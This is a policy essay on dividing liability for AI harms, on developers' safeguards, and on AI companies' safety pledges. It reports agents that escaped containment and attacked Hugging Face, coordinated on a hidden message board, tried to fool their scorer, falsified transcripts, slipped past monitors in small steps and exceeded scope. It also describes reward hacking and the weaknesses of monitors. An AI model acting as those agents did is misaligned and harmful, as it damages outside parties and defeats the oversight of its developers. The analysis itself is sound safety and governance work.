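Hilbert's proposal, published in the journal PNAS in late 2026, divides responsibility according to the stages of building and using a model.

| Layer | Decision | Who makes it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The objective | Investors and the developer | The system's basic abilities and known ways of failing |
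| 1 | Training data and corrections | The developer | The same |
| 2 | Application, audience and safeguards | The provider or deployer | Unsuitable uses, weak safeguards, misleading promises |
| 3 | Prompts | The user | Harmful instructions and misuse |
| 4 | Vigilance during use | The user or operator | Ignoring warnings or signs of harm |

Within each layer, a party that intended the harm is more culpable than one that knew it would happen, which is more culpable than one that recklessly ignored the risk or carelessly missed it. Courts would then divide liability in proportion, except where several parties' contributions cannot be separated, in which case each could have to pay for the whole harm. For long supply chains, Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, where each contributor owes its share unless it can prove otherwise.

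Hilbert's scheme puts developers first in time without assuming that they bear the largest share of responsibility, which seems right. But intention is a poor guide to who could have prevented a harm. The developer of a general-purpose model rarely intends anything specific, so it tends to look less culpable than a deployer or user, even when it could easily have prevented the harm. Hilbert partly corrects for this by also asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. His last layer oddly lists users and operators but not developers, who are often the only people able to see the same fault recur across thousands of conversations. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

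The five cases below test these ideas. In each, responsibility depends on who had control, who had knowledge, and who could most easily have prevented the harm.

### An agent in an internal test

A developer gives its newest agent a difficult task inside a test environment. The agent finds a misconfigured connection, reaches the internet and damages a stranger's servers.

The developer chose the task, the tools and the network. It could not have predicted this particular escape, but it was running the test because it did not know what the agent could do. Disconnecting a test machine is also far cheaper than securing every server the agent might reach. If the agent's logs had contained a warning of the danger, *Operational Agency* would go further and treat the developer as knowing whatever its system had brought to light. It would also expect more monitoring from developers whose systems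 predict better.

There is no deployer or user here to share the blame, so the developer is primarily responsible in all four senses. It cannot delegate its duty to contain the agent. Although another company made the software that was supposed to contain it, the developer chose to rely on that software, and the stranger had no say in the choice. The software company may also deserve some of the blame, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the suppliers of agents' tools often fall outside the categories of the EU AI Act.

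### A bank that ignores the documented limits

A developer states in its documentation that its model is meant for summarizing documents and that nobody has tested it on credit decisions. A bank uses the model to approve mortgages anyway, and it unfairly rejects applicants from certain neighborhoods.

In a case like this, developers and deployers usually each have part of the relevant knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while deployers customize the models for the settings where harm occurs. Here the bank bears primary responsibility, because the documentation gave it the knowledge it would otherwise have lacked and it controlled how the model was used. It could have tested the model on old applications or not used it for mortgages.

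*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes the common practice of holding a machine's operator responsible, and turning to the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. This model worked as specified, so that practice also makes the operator responsible.

The developer still had to state the limits clearly. Cooper and colleagues observe that it is hard to separate a maker's responsibility to specify appropriate uses from a customer's responsibility to check that its own use is appropriate. If the warning was on page 90 and the developer's sales staff had recommended the model for lending, the developer would share the blame, and perhaps bear most of it. The same would be true if the developer had noticed thousands of mortgage decisions passing through its servers and said nothing. A contract could make the bank pay for any harm, but it would not change what either company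 owed the applicants.

### A user who means harm

A man uses a model on the developer's servers to help him write malicious software, then attacks a clinic. He lies about his purpose throughout.

The user who attacked the clinic deserves most of the blame, since he alone knew the plan and wanted the result. He could also have prevented the harm with no effort by not attacking, but a safety plan that relies on attackers to change their minds is useless. Among those willing to prevent the attack, the developer may well be able to do so most easily, because it can refuse such requests and watch for suspicious patterns across many accounts. The developer must therefore act first.

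The safeguard has to work against someone trying to defeat it. Happe and colleagues point out that requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions prevents accidents but does not stop attackers, who will approve every action.

The developer's responsibility afterward depends on how hard the man had to work to get the model's help. Hilbert would ask whether the man's instructions dominated the result and whether he got around reasonable safeguards. The developer may have done everything it owed if he spent weeks defeating a well-tested system, but not if the model helped as soon as he claimed to be a student.

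### An open-weight model without its safeguards

A developer publishes a model's parameters. A stranger retrains the model to refuse nothing, then posts the new version online. Someone else uses it to defraud pensioners.

Once a stranger has a copy of an open model, the developer cannot control it, identify the stranger or see whether they use it for fraud. Hilbert argues that some liability should shift from the developer to anyone downstream who removes the safeguards from a model they access through the developer's servers. He thinks adequate warnings should shift liability in the same way for open models.

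This is reasonable up to a point, since the stranger acted deliberately and the fraudster even more so. But anyone who publishes a model can expect somebody to remove its safeguards. The developer's main chance to prevent the harm comes before publication, when it can still hold the model back. It should therefore judge the release by what the model could do without its safeguards.

Suppose a developer releases a model and a stranger removes its safeguards. If the stripped model writes fraudulent emails only slightly better than tools anyone can already get, withholding it would have prevented little, and the fraudster and the stranger bear the most responsibility. But if the stripped model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer bears the most responsibility in most of the ways that matter. It had the only easy opportunity to prevent a catastrophe, and it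 cannot pass that duty to strangers by giving them the means to cause one. Whoever uses the weapon would still deserve the most blame.

Withholding models also has drawbacks. Hilbert notes that open models can help when closed ones refuse to cooperate on safety grounds. Happe and colleagues find that ethical traditions in security differ on this question, with one favoring constrained deployment and another open release. A developer that publishes a model after weighing its benefits against the danger of a version stripped of its safeguards has met its duty at that stage, even if someone later misuses the model.

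### A chatbot and a user in crisis

A woman has been talking every night for months to a general-purpose chatbot run by its developer. One night she writes that she wants to die. The chatbot answers in its usual affectionate tone and does not suggest that she get help.

The user chose to use the chatbot and knows more about her own life than the developer does. But someone in crisis may be unable to protect herself, and she cannot see how the system will respond. The developer can train the model to recognize messages from people in crisis, direct them to help and stop encouraging them to rely on it. It also knows that some users will be in crisis. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates would be 630,000 people out of 900 million. The figure covers a different kind of crisis, but it shows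 that a company with that many users will regularly encounter even rare problems.

Some evidence suggests that developers can do much better when they try. On a child-safety test that Hilbert cites, models' safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. These results may not carry over to adults in crisis, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to the limits of the technology. The developer bears primary responsibility here in all four senses.

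The answer changes if another company built the chatbot on the developer's model, gave it a romantic personality and marketed it to lonely teenagers. That company bears the larger share of responsibility because it knows its audience and can most easily change the personality. Hilbert reaches a similar conclusion about a chatbot that fails to connect a message about a school shooting with later questions about a particular school and local gun shops. If the company that designed the chat interface had removed the chatbot's memory between messages, responsibility shifts from the model's developer toward that company.

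### The case against putting developers first

The best reason to doubt that developers have primary responsibility is that deployers know more about the setting in which a model is used. A hospital knows which patients are fragile, which nurses are overworked and which of the model's errors a doctor would catch. A developer with thousands of customers cannot know this about all of them. If it tried to make its model safe for every setting, it would probably block many harmless uses and still miss some dangerous ones. Telling hospitals that the developer has primary responsibility for the model might also encourage them to check its output less.

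But deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes, so they may recognize a problem without being able to fix it. Saeri and colleagues add that for the most severe harms, deployers and users would act too late or on too small a scale. The objection therefore holds for harms that depend on the setting, like the bank's mortgages, but is much weaker for dangers in the model itself, which every deployer inherits.

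Even a perfectly careful developer makes only its own models safe. Happe and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, showing that American companies accounted for over 52% of model use in May 2026 and Chinese companies for more than 35%. No developer can compel the others to be careful, but a government can, at least within its borders, and governments together could reach further. If "responsibility for AI safety" means protecting the public from everyone's models, that responsibility has to fall first on governments.

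A government's duty to protect the public does not relieve developers of their own duties, just as the police's duty to prevent burglary does not relieve anyone of the duty not to burgle. Governments also depend on developers to act first, because they cannot inspect a model they have never heard of. A government can decide in advance who must watch for dangers that fall outside any one company's responsibilities, much as Thompson recommends for large organizations. Otherwise, a developer and a deployer may each do their own part and assume that the other is checking the rest.

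## What building safeguards from within requires

A developer that accepts responsibility for the safety of its systems still needs to know which safeguards to build and how much protection is enough. The best way to check any answer is to apply it to an incident from July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, hundreds of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped them, but it had not switched them on for that test.

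### Training

Training can teach a model which requests to refuse, but agents also have to learn when to stop. An agent rewarded for completing its task may learn to earn the reward in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. An agent with real tools might steal the answers to its test. OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. The agent can earn a reward for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

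Training cannot guarantee good behavior, because it strengthens whatever scores well, including habits the developer has not noticed. OpenAI found that during one training run its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced this behavior. The run contributed to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Only the developer of a closed model can do this work. A bank can instruct a chatbot to stay within its task, but the bank cannot see the training run in which a bad behavior appeared or change the rewards that produced it.

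### The systems around the model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four layers of protection. One is alignment, which means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend. The other three surround the model. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring looks for strange behavior so people can step in. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI wants all four because it does not think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm.

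Each of the outer layers can fail too. Isolation depends on software, which may have undiscovered flaws. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and they work less well when the model leaves out its intentions. The record itself may also be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. A monitor that judges one action at a time can also miss a plan whose steps each look acceptable. In another case, OpenAI describes a model that got around a security scanner this way. OpenAI paused its internal use of that model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

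While a model is in training, usually only the developer can contain it. After release, a deployer can filter its own customers' requests, but only the developer can compare requests across all deployers, and only while the model runs on the developer's servers.

### The company's decisions

Somebody has to decide which protections to use in each test, who may stop it, and when it may start again. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, the larger decisions start with a group of senior staff, who recommend safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

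Good procedures cannot guarantee good decisions, because the people in charge may be in a hurry or may not have heard what their staff have seen. Outsiders can rarely make these decisions for them, because they usually do not know that the model exists.

### Why developers cannot owe a guarantee

Suppose agents do something harmful once in every million actions. At 100 million actions a day, they would cause 100 harmful failures a day, or 36,500 a year. An extra safeguard that caught 99% of these failures would leave one a day. Without that safeguard, getting down to one failure a year would require agents that fail only once in 36.5 billion actions.

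No developer could show by testing alone that it had reached that rate. If a test of *n* independent actions produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So the developer would need about 110 billion actions without a failure, which is three years of use at 100 million actions a day. The test conditions would also have to match real use, and the developer would presumably have replaced the model by then.

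Failure rates also vary enormously with the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of its Claude models at work that found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, or one in 120 million. An earlier search had found three of those four cases among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far worse result. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. A developer that quotes a failure rate therefore has to say what the model was doing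 and which safeguards were on.

A duty to guarantee safety would amount to a ban on running these models, but that does not excuse every failure. A rate of 100 failures a day may be tolerable if the typical failure is a wrong date in a summary, but it is intolerable if the typical failure is a break-in at a hospital. A developer that cannot lower that rate of break-ins can still choose not to run the model.

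### Three possible standards

One standard, best available practice, requires a developer to do what the most careful developers do. It can always be met, because somebody is already meeting it, and outsiders can check it by comparing companies. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published policies on testing for severe risks and guarding against them. But the best practice in a young industry can still be poor. If every lab tests its hacking agents on a badly isolated network, a lab that does the same meets the standard.

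British safety law instead requires that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable. A company has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing a break-in that does $50 million of damage, for an expected loss of $1 million. A monitor that costs $100,000 and prevents nine break-ins in ten is worth $900,000, so the developer must install it. That leaves an expected loss of $100,000, so another precaution that would halve the remaining loss is worth $50,000. The developer should still pay for it if it costs $60,000, because the standard is designed to favor safety, but not if it costs $5 million.

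This standard does not depend on what rivals do. Its weakness is that a developer could take every reasonable precaution with an extremely dangerous model and still leave an unacceptable risk.

A safety case addresses the risk that remains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as an organized, evidence-backed explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its four parts are scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For a hacking test, the scope might be one model on one network for two weeks. The objective might be to keep the chance of an agent reaching any outside system below one in 10,000. The developer would argue that the network has no route out and that a monitor would catch an escape in time. The evidence would be the results of staff trying to break out themselves.

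The stated level of remaining risk is useful because other people can dispute it. They can ask why one in 10,000 is acceptable, or whether the evidence supports a number that small, which for AI it often will not. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody has seen before. The company still thinks that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards agents for success.

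### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other, but they found ways to do both. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know the agents had built a shared message board.

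The test was a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some were impossible, which their designers had not intended. On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

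The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some wrote in their reasoning that the company was outside the scope of their task but went ahead anyway. Others refused to take part. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California sued the company in November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint describes an attack of about two and a half days, which OpenAI learned of days later when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's timeline, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16, and an OpenAI security alert on July 19 led staff to the connection the next day. Capacity's *OpenAI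 AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026) also credits Hugging Face with detecting the intrusion. In either account, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### What was missing

OpenAI had isolated these agents, but the isolation failed. OpenAI had not given them the standing instructions, classifiers and automatic reviews that surround its public models. In later experiments, it found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. OpenAI also had not run its chain-of-thought monitor on the agents, although it was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents.

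OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since used hindsight to improve its monitoring. METR's investigation does not settle this, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside its scope. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which give good evidence of what the agents did.

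OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hacking would stop testers from learning how well a model can hack. But the test could still have included a monitor that only watches, since that would not make an agent any worse at hacking.

By the standard of best available practice, OpenAI fell short on monitoring but not on classifiers. Anthropic describes running hacking tests without cyber safeguards as standard, so the missing classifiers were normal for the industry. The missing monitor fell below the standard because OpenAI itself was doing better elsewhere.

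Leaving the monitor off also fails the test of reasonable practicability. OpenAI had already built the monitor, and by late August the company required monitoring for all training and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. That suggests OpenAI could have afforded to run the monitor in June.

A safety case would have been the most demanding safeguard. Before restarting the tests in July, OpenAI would have had to explain why agents that had already reached the internet would not do so again. But this would have helped only if the people writing the case knew what the team had seen in May. OpenAI had tested its isolation and believed it worked, so without that knowledge they could still have written a persuasive case. A developer is therefore also responsible for making sure that staff warnings reliably reach the people who decide whether a test may run.

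Reasonable practicability is the best of the three standards for deciding what a developer must build, because it still applies when the whole industry is careless. A developer about to run a dangerous model also needs a safety case, because a risk may be too large to take even after the developer has reduced it as far as practicable.

OpenAI's leaders could have required the missing safeguards. Hugging Face didn't know the test was happening, so it could not have required them. A government could have, but only through rules that cover tests inside a company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now urges governments to adopt rules that could cover such tests, by requiring developers, among others, to secure the systems they control.

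### Models the public never sees

A model can be dangerous before it is released. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access.

OpenAI's policy had partly addressed this. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework barred OpenAI from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Once a model reached the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework also required safeguards during development, even if OpenAI did not plan to release the model. A High model that OpenAI did not plan to release could therefore run with fewer protections than a public model would need, as long as it was below Critical.

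An unreleased model can be more dangerous than a public one. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons OpenAI gives for controlling research more strictly. Unreleased models have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem about fluids. During training, agents take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

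The Hugging Face attack was one of many escapes. According to Stanciuc's report on the complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint is one side's case in a lawsuit, but this figure came from OpenAI. It may include minor episodes, but some were clearly serious. The state says that agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

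None of those organizations had agreed to the risk, so the duty that comes from endangering people without their consent covers unreleased models too.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

OpenAI responded in August with tighter isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems and disclosed six more incidents.

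These measures were tested on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training while it investigated. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch had failed. Detection had improved greatly since July, but the ability to stop agents had not kept up. That month, agents were active for 11 days between setting up the new message board and triggering the alert that exposed them.

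OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the control system goes down. In October, the company said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

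The November document groups these measures into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
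| External deployment | The public and other organizations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterward |

This plan fills the main gaps exposed in July. OpenAI now monitors all use of frontier models in research and by staff. It keeps testing its isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It says it will stop training or withhold the release if the evidence of safety is insufficient.

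The riskiest step may be the move to internal deployment, when a model leaves isolation and gains access to the company's code and systems. OpenAI then has to rely more on alignment, the layer it trusts least during research. It tests alignment before this step, but a model that has behaved well in isolation has had fewer chances to do damage.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has passed its reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes bringing in four outside groups, including METR, to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These groups can find problems OpenAI has missed, but OpenAI still decides whether to run the model.

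### Anthropic's disclosures and the doubts of staff

Anthropic's four break-ins began with a simpler mistake. In tests built by an outside partner, Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them on the real internet. This makes the models' conduct easier to understand, but Anthropic did not put all the blame on its partner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases and the one at the UK institute to a failure of operational security and to two flaws in the models: they reasoned their way toward conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

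The British case also shows that containing a model sometimes depends on people other than its developer. The UK institute ran that test and deliberately provided internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. A developer that gives outside testers a model with its safeguards off should still set conditions for how they contain it, and Anthropic says it has now developed practices for such testers.

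In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behavior. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

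Both companies deserve credit for these disclosures, since outsiders might never have learned of many of the incidents otherwise. The disclosures also suggest that the problem extends beyond one careless test at one company.

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

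Employees' fears are weaker evidence than test results, and Axios's sources may not be typical of their colleagues. But these employees have seen models that almost nobody else has, so their doubts deserve some weight.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July incident supports this. Withholding a model protects people from customers who would misuse it, but does much less to protect a company in Hugging Face's position. If a developer cannot contain a model in its own tests, it should stop running that model until it can.

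## What developers have promised, and whether they kept their word

Since 2023, the largest AI companies have repeatedly promised, usually alongside a president or prime minister, to test their models, secure them and let outsiders check the results. Even if developers already have a general duty to build safeguards, a promise adds to that duty because it is more specific and entitles people to complain when a company breaks it.

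### What a promise adds

It is easier to tell whether a company kept a specific promise than whether it met a duty to take reasonable care. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether reasonable care requires hiring an outside auditor. If the company promised to hire one by December 31, they only have to check whether it did.

A promise is also made to someone. If a man promises to feed his neighbor's cat and forgets, a passer-by may think less of him, but the neighbor herself has grounds to complain, and only she could have released him from the promise. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that this is because a promise gives assurance. The man knew his neighbor wanted to be sure the cat would be fed, and he led her to count on him.

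It is less obvious to whom a company owes a public pledge. Companies make safety pledges so that customers will trust them and, perhaps, so that legislators will hold off. Announcing a plan might not by itself create an obligation to anyone, but if a government delays a law because companies promised to test their models, the companies have benefited from the promise and owe the testing to the people the law would have protected. A president who lost interest in the pledge therefore could not release them from it.

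A developer that breaks a promise to have a model audited does wrong, even if the model turns out to be harmless and no court will act. Keeping its promises doesn't fulfill a developer's whole duty to make its systems safe. A company that hires its auditor on time must still fix a danger that the auditor missed and its own staff found.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect their parameters from theft, and to report publicly what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies meant the pledges to last until laws covered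 the same issues, but nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them.

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea led a summit in Seoul that produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 20 organizations agreed to them. By a summit in Paris in February 2025, each had to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. This was easier to check than most of the 2023 pledges, because anyone could see whether a framework had been published by the deadline. But each company decided how demanding its own framework would be, and some later weakened theirs or made them depend on what rivals did.

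### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised:

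1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
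4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." They added that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they were committed to the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Six leading companies have therefore accepted in writing that they have a duty to develop their technology safely whether or not the law requires it, though they did not write that their own efforts would be enough.

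Trump spoke of self-policing and called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump's explanation was that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

It makes more sense to read the first step as a promise by each company to build controls designed to prevent break-ins than as a literal guarantee that models will never break into anything, which no developer can give. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would not prove that a company had broken that promise, but running a hacking test with the monitor switched off probably would.

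Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. Outside testing, for example, was one of the 2023 commitments. But the second step addresses a real failing. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An internal team with the power to delay a test might have made those concerns harder to ignore.

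### Overseers and deadlines

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A few days later he named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

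The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at this first meeting. One of the vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force can now complain on the public's behalf when a company breaks the accord, but it has no legal power to punish the company.

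Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards.

The accord contained no dates. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
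|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene the board's independent committee to check that the company is keeping the accord |

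The dates make the accord much easier to check, because a journalist can ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is. But the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline by hiring one on December 31 and giving it nothing to examine until the summer. None of the four steps requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The last commitment is also worded more weakly than the rest, since the companies only "will aim to have" the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

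### The Paris Declaration

In November, nine governments and nine companies signed a different pledge, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The governments include Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States or China. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the declaration and the White House accord. Hugging Face signed the declaration four months after the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

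The promises companies made in Paris vary in strength, depending largely on the verb used. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use. But they only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and of protecting researchers who report problems, which is weaker than promising to do either.

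The promise to support outside evaluation has conditions that may keep it from changing much. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already turns evaluators away could argue that the promise doesn't require it to do anything new.

The declaration is stronger than the accord in one respect, because its signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, under those authorities' oversight. However, it sets no deadlines and assigns no particular body to check compliance.

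The commitment on shutdowns is probably the most useful part. It covers models that the public never sees, and investigators can check after an incident whether the shutdown worked. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026, before the company had signed. A similar failure now would be much harder to reconcile with its promises.

### How well companies have kept their pledges

The most careful study of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI did best with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

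A zero for security means that a company had disclosed nothing that earned credit, not that its security is bad. The company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail. A company can also earn a high score by disclosing a lot and still have a serious gap in its safeguards. OpenAI led this ranking about a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in does not make the study wrong, because the 2023 security pledge was about people stealing models, and nobody had scored companies on whether their models would break into someone else's servers.

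A company's disclosures are better evidence of whether it kept its word when disclosure is what it promised. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had committed to report publicly on its models, but it released this one without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. Google published a card some weeks later, when people were already using the model.

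The record on the Seoul commitments is mixed. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, all of them among the 20 signatories, so the other eight had apparently not published one. Elon Musk's xAI met the February deadline with a draft, promised a revised version within three months, and took until August. Having a policy is little evidence that it is any good or that the company follows it, and OpenAI had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

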